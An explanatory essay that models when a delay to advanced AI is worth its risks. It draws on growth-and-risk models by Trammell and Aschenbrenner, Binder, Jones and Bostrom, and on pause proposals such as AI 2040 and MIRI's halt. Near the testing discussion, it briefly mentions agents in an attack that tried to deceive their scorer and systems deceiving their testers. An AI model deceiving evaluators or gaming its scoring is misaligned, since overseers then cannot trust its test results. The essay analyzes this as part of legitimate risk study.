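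The 0.1% figure is 870 times higher and covers human-made dangers. In his first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) calls it a widely used benchmark and cites the economist Nicholas Stern, who used it in his work on climate change. The figure is an assumption that nobody can check against a record of past human extinctions.

In The Precipice (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Adding his figures for other environmental damage, other technologies and unforeseen dangers brings the total human-made risk apart from AI to about 9%, or roughly 0.09% a year. He put the risk from misaligned AI alone at one in ten. These are one philosopher's judgements, and he presented them as rough.

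A stagnant world might be safer than Ord's figures suggest, because he was describing a century of continued invention. If invention stopped, the nuclear arsenals would remain, but biologists would not acquire the more powerful tools that presumably account for much of his pandemic estimate. If pandemic risk fell by nine-tenths while nuclear and climate risk stayed the same, the three risks would total about 0.5% a century. Humanity would then have about a 95% chance of surviving a thousand years.

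The danger could also grow during stagnation. More governments and small groups might acquire existing weapons, and nobody would be developing new vaccines or better ways to detect an outbreak.

### Why permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe

Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner start from a model in which the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. They use "technology" broadly, so that it includes vaccines and the theory of nuclear deterrence as well as the weapons. If *X* is the cumulative risk over all future time, the chance that humanity never destroys itself is

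*S* = e^(−*X*).

This chance is above zero only if *X* is finite. If technology stays at one level forever, the hazard rate stays constant and *X* grows without limit. Permanent stagnation at any positive hazard rate therefore makes a catastrophe certain, though with a hazard of one in a million per year it would take a million years on average.

Surviving indefinitely requires a hazard rate that keeps falling fast enough. An annual hazard of 0.1% that declined by 1% a year would add up to a cumulative risk of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the hazard fell only in proportion to 1 divided by the time elapsed, the cumulative risk would be infinite, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

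Faster progress helps in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity spends a century at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.1% a year and another century at 0.2% before it reaches technology that is practically safe. The cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the chance of survival is 74%. If humanity moves twice as fast, it spends fifty years at each level, the cumulative risk falls to 0.15, and the chance of survival rises to 86%.

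People living through the faster version would see the hazard rate double after fifty years instead of a hundred. They could easily conclude that speed was making the world more dangerous, even though it was lowering the total risk of catastrophe.

In this model, speeding up raises the long-run chance of survival if a safe level exists. If none exists, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger of going backwards by imagining that a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

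The result also applies to some kinds of slow growth. In Jones's Empty Planet, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling as the population shrinks, which would leave technology stuck at a level that still carries some hazard.

A stagnant society might still become safer without new technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post on an earlier version of the paper, points out that ideas on paper do no direct damage. A civilization could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. A society whose incomes had not risen for centuries could still dismantle its arsenal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner might count a disarmament treaty as a technological advance, but signing one would not require economic growth.

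### How wealth pays for safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

In their second model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner decides what fraction *x* they actually consume. The rest goes on safety, either as direct spending or as output lost when governments ban dangerous processes. The hazard rate is

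δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *k* is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. They assume that β is larger than α. People could then keep their consumption fixed, put all the gains from new technology into safety, and see the hazard fall. If β were not larger, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent a catastrophe.

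While people are poor, the planner lets them consume everything, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner cuts *x* and the hazard falls. Economists call a similar rise and fall in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the one in risk the "existential risk Kuznets curve".

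The effect of wealth on these choices depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the main example, γ is 1.5, and people today value a year of life at about four times their annual consumption. By the same formula, people four times as rich would value it at about ten times their own annual consumption. If γ were 1 or less, the hazard would not fall fast enough, and a catastrophe would be certain even under the planner's best policy. Most estimates put γ above 1.

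The example starts in 1949 and sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks around the middle of this century at nearly 0.2% and then declines slowly. In this example, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival from today.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then ask what would happen if technology jumped ahead by ten years overnight. Humanity would skip the next ten years of risk, which add up to about 0.011. Its chance of survival would be multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011, and would rise from 65% to about 65.7%.

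The calculation also works in reverse. If all progress stopped for ten years at today's hazard rate and then continued as before, the delay would add 0.01 to the cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. A century's halt would lower it by about six points, to 59%.

Wealth effects can also support caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that societies value additional growth less as they get richer, which is a reason, all else being equal, to give safety more weight than faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would reply that faster growth leads societies to adopt safer policies sooner. Both sides agree about how wealth changes people's priorities but disagree about which policy to pursue now.

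### How the argument changed from 2019 to 2025

In the model in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, scientists can work on either consumer technology or safety technology, and growth depends on the number of people available to do research. Aschenbrenner simulated thirty years in which the population grew by 2% a year instead of 1%. The hazard rate rose faster at first, but people sooner became rich enough to invest in safety, and the chance of long-run survival was 20.8% instead of 19.3%.

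He wrote that the result should strike "fear of even short-term stagnation" into everyone who cares about the distant future. His numbers don't support that much alarm. If everything stood still for twenty years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and then carried on as before, the chance of survival would fall from 19.3% to about 18.9%. The 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* still claimed that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

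The draft also describes a case in which a growing population is doomed whatever it does. This happens if consumption raises the hazard much more strongly than safety spending lowers it and new ideas become harder to find at a fast enough rate. For example, it could happen if 1% more consumption raised the hazard by 0.75% while 1% more safety lowered it by less than 0.5%. Aschenbrenner thought this case "surprisingly possible" on the thin evidence he had.

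The 2019 and 2024 versions both set today's hazard at about 0.1%, but the 2019 version gives a 19% chance of survival and the 2024 version gives 65%. The cumulative hazard is nearly four times as large in the 2019 version because its hazard rate keeps rising for centuries. Both simulations are illustrations, and their survival figures depend mostly on the assumed shape of the future hazard curve, which nobody can observe.

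Aschenbrenner and Trammell replaced the detailed growth model with the simpler ones described above and broadened the paper's claim. In the 2024 version, they call the supposed trade-off between technological progress and long-run survival "typically illusory".

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* is more qualified. According to its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) now look for the growth rate that minimizes risk. They say this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below it there is no trade-off between consumption and safety. Above it, there can be a trade-off, so progress can be too fast.

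In *Strategy*, the business blog 2PM quotes a passage from the new version that explains why. Some risk comes from experiments, and that risk may grow more than proportionally with their pace. The safest growth rate is then finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive." 2PM concludes that caution should mean steering growth rather than slowing it. But the safest rate could be positive and still far below today's, in which case slowing down would be right.

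### When the danger lies in the step itself

The results on stagnation are about state risk, which builds up over time. AI catastrophe is largely a transition risk, because much of the danger comes with the launch of a new system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk.

To study such risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard per year by 2^ζ and halves the time taken, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1):

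- With ζ = 1, speed makes no difference. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are equally dangerous in total over ten years or a hundred. Jones's models of risky technology share this assumption.
- With ζ below 1, going faster lowers the total risk.
- With ζ above 1, going faster raises it. Several laboratories that launch untested systems at once might leave nobody time to learn from the first failure.

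Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that if all risk is transition risk, complete stagnation is the safest path, because the hazard is zero when nobody develops anything new. Their conclusion that stagnation makes a catastrophe certain requires some state risk.

The real world has both kinds. Suppose that humanity needs 100 years at today's speed to reach a safe level of technology, with a state hazard of 0.1% a year on the way, and that ζ = 2. The state risk adds up to 0.1 at today's speed and halves if people go twice as fast, while the transition risk doubles. The chance of reaching safety then depends on how large the transition risk is to begin with:

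| Speed of progress | Transition risk of 0.025 at today's speed | Transition risk of 0.4 at today's speed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 67% | 61% |
| Half of today's | 81% | 67% |
| Today's | 88% | 61% |
| Twice today's | 90% | 43% |

The best speed is twice today's with the small transition risk and half of today's with the large one. In both cases, humanity would certainly perish if progress stopped forever. The numbers are invented, but both cases are consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later claim, so we can learn little from that claim about whether to speed up or slow down from here.

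With good policy, acceleration can lower even transition risk. If faster experiments make the world more dangerous, people who already give up consumption for safety will give up more. Under the planner's policy, and with the values of β and γ from the main example, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 5. This applies only once society has begun making these sacrifices, which in the main example happens around 2050. Before then, the limit on ζ is still 1.

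Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that this model exaggerates how cheaply people can make several experiments safe at once. Testing sewage for new diseases gives early warning of an outbreak however many laboratories are at work, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

### Speeding up everything and speeding up AI

The 2024 paper analyzes a speedup of all technologies in the same proportion, so its results do not cover an acceleration of AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

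They also construct a case in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is the number of years from now. This factor could represent treaties, institutions and safety methods that improve at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

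Many supporters of a pause believe AI is in roughly this position, with capabilities advancing faster than the methods for controlling them. The paper gives no evidence on whether they are right. It shows that if they are, speeding up AI could lower the chance of survival, even though speeding up everything evenly might raise it.

Commentators have overlooked this distinction. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarizes the 2024 paper and concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." That conclusion follows from the paper only if AI brings safety technology forward at least as much as it brings danger forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their results are not an argument against regulating the use of dangerous technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

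Pausing one technology can cause harm elsewhere in the economy. *Safe stasis fallacy*, a forum post that criticizes treating technological stagnation as safe, gives the example of nuclear power. Opponents delayed it, but demand for electricity kept growing, so power companies burned more coal. Likewise, a ban on large AI models might push developers towards many smaller systems that are harder to monitor. Someone who proposes a pause has to consider what people would do instead.

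### Who pays for safety

The planner in these models acts for the whole world, but no such planner exists. In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that protection from existential risk is a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, so it has a reason to let others pay. The 2024 paper cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional cost–benefit standards.

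This failure could greatly reduce humanity's chance of survival. A country with a twentieth of the world's people might count only a twentieth of the value of survival. Under the equations and numbers from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, a planner who did so would start spending on safety about a century later than one who counted the full value, and humanity's chance of long-run survival would fall from 65% to below 5%.

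Faster progress would still raise that small chance slightly, because even this planner spends more on safety as the world gets richer. Selfish governments alone therefore do not reverse the case for speed against state risk. Only a failure that stops greater wealth from improving safety could reverse it.

Competition could prevent greater wealth from reducing the risk. In the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader quotes Shulman's criticism that the model assumes a collective choice of policy and leaves out rivalry. Two rich states that fear each other may spend their extra wealth on weapons, and each may take risks with AI because it expects the other to do so.

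AI itself might also break the link. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world that runs on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy. If that AI does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth increases the hazard rate. In one version, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows at a constant percentage rate, the hazard rises by the same amount every year.

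Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes that people who want more safety can still buy it, which isn't true in this model. The difference matters most for AI, because a society that had lost control of its AI systems could be extremely rich but unable to spend any of its wealth on protecting itself.

### Whether the danger will ever pass

Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that advocates of this hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it has received surprisingly little defence given its importance, and they offer the Kuznets curve to support it. They report that Thorstad criticized the model in an earlier draft, and they believe the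 current version withstands his criticism.

The Kuznets curve suggests why danger might fall, but there is little evidence that it will. Pollution has fallen in many rich countries, where people could see dirty air and vote against it. Voters rarely get such a visible warning about extinction. Aschenbrenner admitted in 2019 that the rise and fall in risk could take hundreds or thousands of years, so the prediction is hard to test.

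If Thorstad's doubts are right, the argument against stagnation is much weaker, but so is the usual argument for preventing an AI catastrophe. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and removing all risk for the next century would raise that to only 1,100. On the impersonal view, extinction is so much worse than delay because it could cost humanity a future of a billion years, but a future that long is realistic only if the hazard rate eventually becomes extremely low.

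People can also accept that safety lies ahead without wanting to rush towards it. In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant imagines that humanity is now at a low level of risk and must climb a "risk mountain" to reach a safer level beyond. They suggest that stagnation might be better if the peak is very high, as it might be for advanced AI. They would also like to lower the peak by spending more on safety while growth continues.

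Suppose the hazard today is 0.01% a year and crossing the mountain carries a cumulative risk of 3, which means a 5% chance of survival. If humanity never crossed, it would last 10,000 years on average. On a person-affecting view, staying put is clearly better. On an impersonal view, crossing immediately is better than never crossing, because a 5% chance of a billion years is worth far more than 10,000 years.

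Both views might favour crossing later. A thousand years of stagnation would add 0.1 to the cumulative risk. If people used that time to make the crossing safer, and reduced its risk from 3 to 2, the total would be 2.1 and the chance of survival would rise from 5% to 12%. If they learned nothing, the chance of survival would fall to about 4.5%.

### A stagnation that ends

A finite stagnation adds the hazard of its own years and, unlike a permanent one, leaves open the chance of reaching safety afterwards. If the hazard rate stays constant, the chance that a catastrophe happens before progress resumes is:

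| Length of stagnation | Hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year | Hazard of 0.01% a year | Hazard of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 years | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

A thousand-year stagnation would probably be fatal at the highest of these rates, even if growth were certain to resume afterwards, but humanity would probably survive it at the middle rate. So whether humanity can recover from such a stagnation depends as much on the hazard rate as on any obstacle to renewed growth.

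When the length of a stagnation is uncertain, using the average length can overstate the risk. In MacAskill's example, stagnation lasts either two centuries or ten thousand years, with an average of 1,180 years. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a stagnation of exactly 1,180 years would have a 69% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance in his example is only about 26%, because the shorter stagnation is more likely.

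A pause in AI adds less risk than these figures if other progress continues. Research on vaccines and the control of nuclear weapons could keep reducing the hazard, so the pause would add only the risk that advanced AI would have removed in that time. If AI would have halved a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a twenty-year delay would raise the cumulative risk by about one percentage point. If AI would have doubled the hazard instead, by helping people make weapons, the same delay would avoid about two percentage points of risk.

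## Calculating how long a delay is worth its risks

On the impersonal view, delaying advanced AI is worthwhile if the delay raises the chance that humanity reaches a long and good future. A delay can do this by making AI safer, but it can also lower the chance if another disaster comes first or the delay never ends.

### The break-even test

Let *p*₀ be the risk of an AI catastrophe if developers launch now, and *p*₁ the risk if they launch after the delay. Let *S* be the chance that humanity survives all other dangers while it waits, and *q* the chance that the delay becomes permanent. Delay is better when

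(1 − *q*) × *S* × (1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀.

Suppose a 50-year delay lowers AI risk from 10% to 5%, and the background hazard is 0.05% a year. The chance of surviving the wait is e^(−0.025), or 97.5%. With *q* = 0, the left side is 0.975 × 0.95 = 92.7%, against 90% for launching now. The delay is worthwhile as long as *q* is below about 2.9%. An earlier example, in which a pause carried a 2% risk of permanent stagnation, would meet this condition by less than one percentage point.

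Suppose the same improvement takes 100 years and the hazard is 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving the wait is 90.5%, so the left side is at most 0.905 × 0.95 = 86%. That is below the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe without a delay, so delaying is worse even if the delay is certain to end. At that hazard, halving a 10% risk is worth waiting at most about 54 years.

When all the risks are small, a rough version of the test is enough. The fall in AI risk, in percentage points, must be larger than the background risk of the waiting period plus *q*.

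Both illustrations depend on what the four numbers include. AI risk here covers only permanent losses. The formula also assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger. If AI would remove only half of the 0.1% hazard, the century-long delay would be slightly better, provided *q* was below about 0.4%.

### The best length of delay

The test compares two launch dates, but finding the best date requires knowing how AI risk changes from year to year. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which compares the background risk that builds up during the wait with the one-off risk of the launch.

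Suppose the background hazard is *h* a year, and AI risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a constant rate *r*. If developers launch after *t* years, the chance of a good outcome is

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

Waiting a little longer multiplies the chance of reaching the launch by slightly less than 1 and the chance of a safe launch by slightly more than 1. The best moment comes when the two effects cancel out. Writing *p* for the AI risk at that moment, this happens when

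*r* × *p* = *h* × (1 − *p*).

The left side is the yearly fall in AI risk. The right side is the yearly chance that some other disaster destroys a future in which the launch would have gone well. Solving for *p* gives the level of risk at which to launch, and the time it takes to reach that level is the best delay:

*p** = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

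With an initial AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year (*r* ≈ 0.105) and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years. By then AI risk has dropped to 0.9%, and the chance of a good outcome is 96%, compared with 80% for launching immediately. With the same AI risks, the best delay on Bostrom's person-affecting view was only eight months.

The exact figure of 29 years matters little because any delay between 20 and 40 years gives about a 96% chance of a good outcome. Most of the benefit comes early. Waiting five years raises the chance from 80% to 88%, and waiting ten years raises it to 92%.

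Once the chance of surviving the wait falls below the chance of a safe launch today, no improvement in AI safety can make up for the delay. With a 20% initial risk and a 0.1% annual hazard, that happens after about 223 years. If the hazard will never fall without AI, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, because waiting forever means certain extinction. People who expect disarmament or better vaccines to reduce the hazard have no reason to accept that risk.

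The best launch date for humanity may also differ from the best date for whoever controls the launch. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war, and cares only about that, would launch when AI risk fell to about 9%, nearly ten times the level that is best for humanity.

### Lost recoverability as an added hazard

So far we have assumed that the delay will end. Suppose instead that each year of waiting brings a small chance *k* that stagnation becomes permanent. The chance of avoiding this for *t* years is e^(−*kt*), which multiplies *P*(*t*) just as the background hazard does, so the formulas stay the same with *h* + *k* in place of *h*.

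If *k*, the chance that stagnation becomes permanent, is 0.2% a year and the background hazard is still 0.1%, the best delay falls from about 29 years to about 19. The chance of a good outcome at the best date falls from 96% to 92%. Over those 19 years, the chance of permanent stagnation adds up to 3.7%.

A society that could certainly restart growth after any stagnation would have *k* = 0. Anything that makes recovery less likely, such as a shrinking population or a ban that nobody can repeal, raises *k* and shortens the best delay. The table gives the best delay for an initial AI risk of 20%.

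| Combined hazard (*h* + *k*) | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 300 years | 51 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% a year | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| 0.3% a year | none | 19 years | 5.5 years |
| 1% a year | none | 8 years | 4 years |

If most of the danger of permanence comes at the start, for instance because the law that creates a pause also makes it nearly impossible to lift, that one-off risk affects whether to begin the pause but not how long it should last, because people have already taken the risk once the pause starts. With a 20% AI risk that falls by 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a 29-year pause would be worth starting unless the one-off chance of permanence was above about 17%.

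### When higher consumption justifies the risk

Binder's model counts only survival, while Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) also counts the value of being richer. As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Switching AI off stops the growth and removes the risk. Another year of AI therefore raises everyone's consumption by a tenth and lowers their chance of surviving to enjoy it by a hundredth. This is worthwhile if people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption.

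If people start out valuing a year of life at six times their consumption, the AI should run at first. As they get richer, that multiple rises towards ten. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
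| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer if γ = 1, but stops after less than five years if γ = 2. Since γ is probably above 1, even a planner who cares about consumption would usually accept only a modest total risk.

The planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Suppose AI cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling average remaining life from 100 years to 200. Someone who cared only about years lived would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death, whatever the value of γ, because extra years of life need not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Longer lives mainly benefit people alive at the time, so they do less to justify haste on the impersonal view.

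In the simple version of Jones's model, switching the AI off also ends growth for good. A planner who could pause the AI, make it safer and run it again later would lose much less by stopping. Houlden's forum post *The AI Dilemma* extends the model to include economic growth from sources other than AI and the option to pause for safety work. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risk. Houlden later found an error in the results on pausing, and the corrected code showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

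### Whether later AI would be safer

All these results depend on how fast AI risk would fall during a delay, which nobody has measured. Researchers can count published papers or failed tests, but they have no record of superintelligence launches from which to estimate that rate.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have a system capable of AGI that they have not yet deployed. Before then, researchers can study only weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can examine the actual system, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting jump a "safety windfall". In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow.

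His reasoning is plausible, but the rates are assumptions. If they are roughly right, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. Suppose AI risk starts at 20%, falls by 5% a year before AGI exists, and falls by 70% in the first year afterwards. If developers reach AGI in five years and wait one more year before launching it, the risk at launch is 4.6%. If they take fifteen years to reach AGI and launch it immediately, the risk is 9.3%.

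The windfall is a weaker reason to hurry towards AGI. Developers who took fifteen years to reach AGI and held the system back for another year would launch at a risk of 2.8%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, their chance of a good outcome would be 95.7%, against 94.8% for developers who reached AGI in five years. Bostrom's case for moving quickly to AGI depends largely on the people who would die in the meantime.

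A delay also requires someone able to hold back the finished system, and a company with a lead of only a few months could not do so for a year on its own.

Testing the real system might show whether it was safe. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. A system with an 80% risk has only about a 0.03% chance of passing five tests, so testing would quickly reveal the danger. But the chance of five passes is 33% at a 20% risk and 59% at a 10% risk, so passing all five would not reliably distinguish those two cases. Researchers would learn even less from testing a system that was trying to deceive them, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to deceive their scorer.

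A general stagnation would probably slow safety research too. If AI risk fell by only 1% a year instead of 10%, the best delay at a 0.1% yearly hazard would be 79 years, and it would raise the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 84%. With an additional 0.2% yearly chance that stagnation becomes permanent, no delay would be worthwhile. A pause limited to frontier AI, while safety research continues in a growing economy, has much better prospects than a pause caused by general decline.

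Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, which may let developers train far more powerful systems as soon as it ends. Bostrom warns that this burst of progress could be more dangerous than steady development, partly because society would have no time to get used to intermediate systems. In the 50-year illustration, suppose safety work cut AI risk from 10% to 5% but the burst added back two percentage points. The delay would then be worthwhile only if *q* was below about 0.8%, instead of 2.9%.

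People's values and institutions would also change during a delay. Governments might use the time to hire experts and write workable rules. Bostrom suggests that a pause could instead bring on a recession in which people come to see the world as a fight over limited resources. A pause that came too early might seem pointless afterwards and leave the public unwilling to support another when it was needed.

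These changes can easily outweigh the others. In the 50-year illustration with *q* = 0, the delay stops being worthwhile if it makes a successful future about 2.9% less valuable on average. Nobody can predict the values of people fifty years from now to within 3%. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer short delays only if values are more likely to get worse than better.

### Proposals for a delay of a year to a decade

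Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of gaining an extra year or two. If the risk of AI catastrophe started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, a two-year delay would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to nearly 84%. Background dangers would reduce that by only about 0.2 percentage points. The case for such a short delay would therefore be strong if safety work progressed that fast. If AI risk fell by only 1% of its level each year, the net gain from two years would be about 0.2 points.

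*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes the US and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries work towards superintelligence and share everything except their models' weights.

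Plan A would not cause economic stagnation. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the most brilliant humans. They confine these systems and use them for safety research, while the economy grows at double-digit and even triple-digit rates.

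Alexander also gives his own view of why the delay should not be much longer:

- The agreement could collapse. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
- A country could use the hidden 1.5% of chips to train a dangerous military AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than a decade.
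- Better chips and algorithms could make the agreement impossible to enforce.
- Other dangers grow in the meantime, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

He concludes that the delay should last decades, not centuries. He imagines AI risk falling and other risks rising until they meet, after which further delay is a mistake. In Binder's model, the delay should end when the yearly fall in AI risk, rather than its level, matches the yearly hazard. After 29 years in the main example, AI risk is still about nine times the yearly hazard, but another year of research would lower that risk by only about 0.1 percentage points.

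Unlike permanent stagnation, a collapsed agreement would lead to a race. If the initial AI risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the hazard is 0.1% a year, a ten-year agreement that holds gives a 92% chance of a good outcome. Even with a 30% chance of collapsing just before it ends, the agreement would be better than launching at once unless the race that followed carried an AI risk above about 48%. A hurried launch with a decade's worth of extra chips might be that dangerous, which is why the plan puts so much effort into controlling the chip supply.

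Plan A includes an irreversible step before superintelligence. Once people are very sure that the AI systems share their aims, perhaps around 2040, they give those systems final control over nuclear weapons and other levers of national power. Alexander argues that waiting would then be much safer, and that humanity could take until 2100 to build superintelligence if necessary. The model supports his argument, since reducing the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year lengthens the best delay from 29 years to 51. But a mistake about those systems would be very hard to undo, so humanity would take on much of the launch risk at the handover.

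Governments might not agree. In reply to the announcement, one reader wrote that politicians who believed in superintelligence might simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. In August, the AI Futures Project added tentative proposals for regulation within the United States, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee.

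OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 ended within weeks, which is evidence against the idea that every pause tends to become permanent. But OpenAI could reverse its decision alone, and competition gave it a strong reason to do so. A treaty that had lasted thirty years would probably be harder to end, because it would have inspectors, budgets and voters who had never known anything else.

### A long halt, or preparation without one

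In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. The halt would last until researchers have "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. Governments would first build what the team calls an Off Switch, the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop AI development on demand.

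The team considers catastrophe highly likely on the present course. In Binder's model, that belief alone doesn't justify a very long wait. If AI risk starts at 80% instead of 20%, and still falls by 10% a year, the best delay at a 0.1% hazard grows from 29 years to 42. If that risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is about 217 years. Much of the disagreement about how long a halt should last is therefore about how hard the safety problem is to solve.

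The result also depends on how much confidence is required before launch. Suppose the world started at a 20% risk and refused to launch until the risk was one in 1,000. If the risk fell by 10% a year, that would take about 50 years. Compared with launching at the best time, waiting that long would lower the chance of a good outcome by about one percentage point at a combined hazard of 0.1% a year, and by six points at 0.3%. A strict standard therefore reduces the chance of a good outcome only slightly, as long as people are confident that the halt can end.

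MIRI's team rates the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under a halt, but the risk of a bad lock-in as medium. It also rates the lock-in risk as medium if governments continue to leave AI mostly to private companies, and as high if the US government races to dominate the technology. If those ratings are right, the risk of lock-in is no reason to prefer either alternative to a halt. But the team favours a halt, and it does not attach probabilities to its ratings.

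Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject an international ban and would not slow AI down now. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on expertise, secure testing and legal powers they could use if serious danger appeared. They argue that regulations are hard to change once in place, which is a concern about *q* in the break-even test. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states.

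Adjusting the delay could work better than fixing it in advance if governments learned in time whether AI was dangerous. Suppose experts put AI risk at 20% because they think it equally likely to be 40% or close to zero. If that risk falls by 10% a year and the combined hazard of waiting is 0.3% a year, a fixed delay of 19 years gives a 92% chance of a good outcome. If tests could reveal the true risk, governments could allow an immediate launch in the safe case and wait about 25 years in the dangerous one. This would raise the average chance of a good outcome to 95%.

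This advantage depends on reliable warnings and governments that act on them. Winter and Bullock themselves say that the necessary institutions take years to build, and that starting only when the dangers are obvious will probably be too late. MIRI's team agrees on the need to prepare, and argues that even people who doubt its view of AI risk should want an Off Switch. Both groups could support the same inspectors and emergency powers while disagreeing about when to use them.

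### Common errors

Assuming that delay carries no risk means setting *S* to 1 and *q* to 0. Another year of waiting is then always worthwhile as long as safety research makes any progress, so the calculation implies permanent delay, which everyone was trying to avoid.

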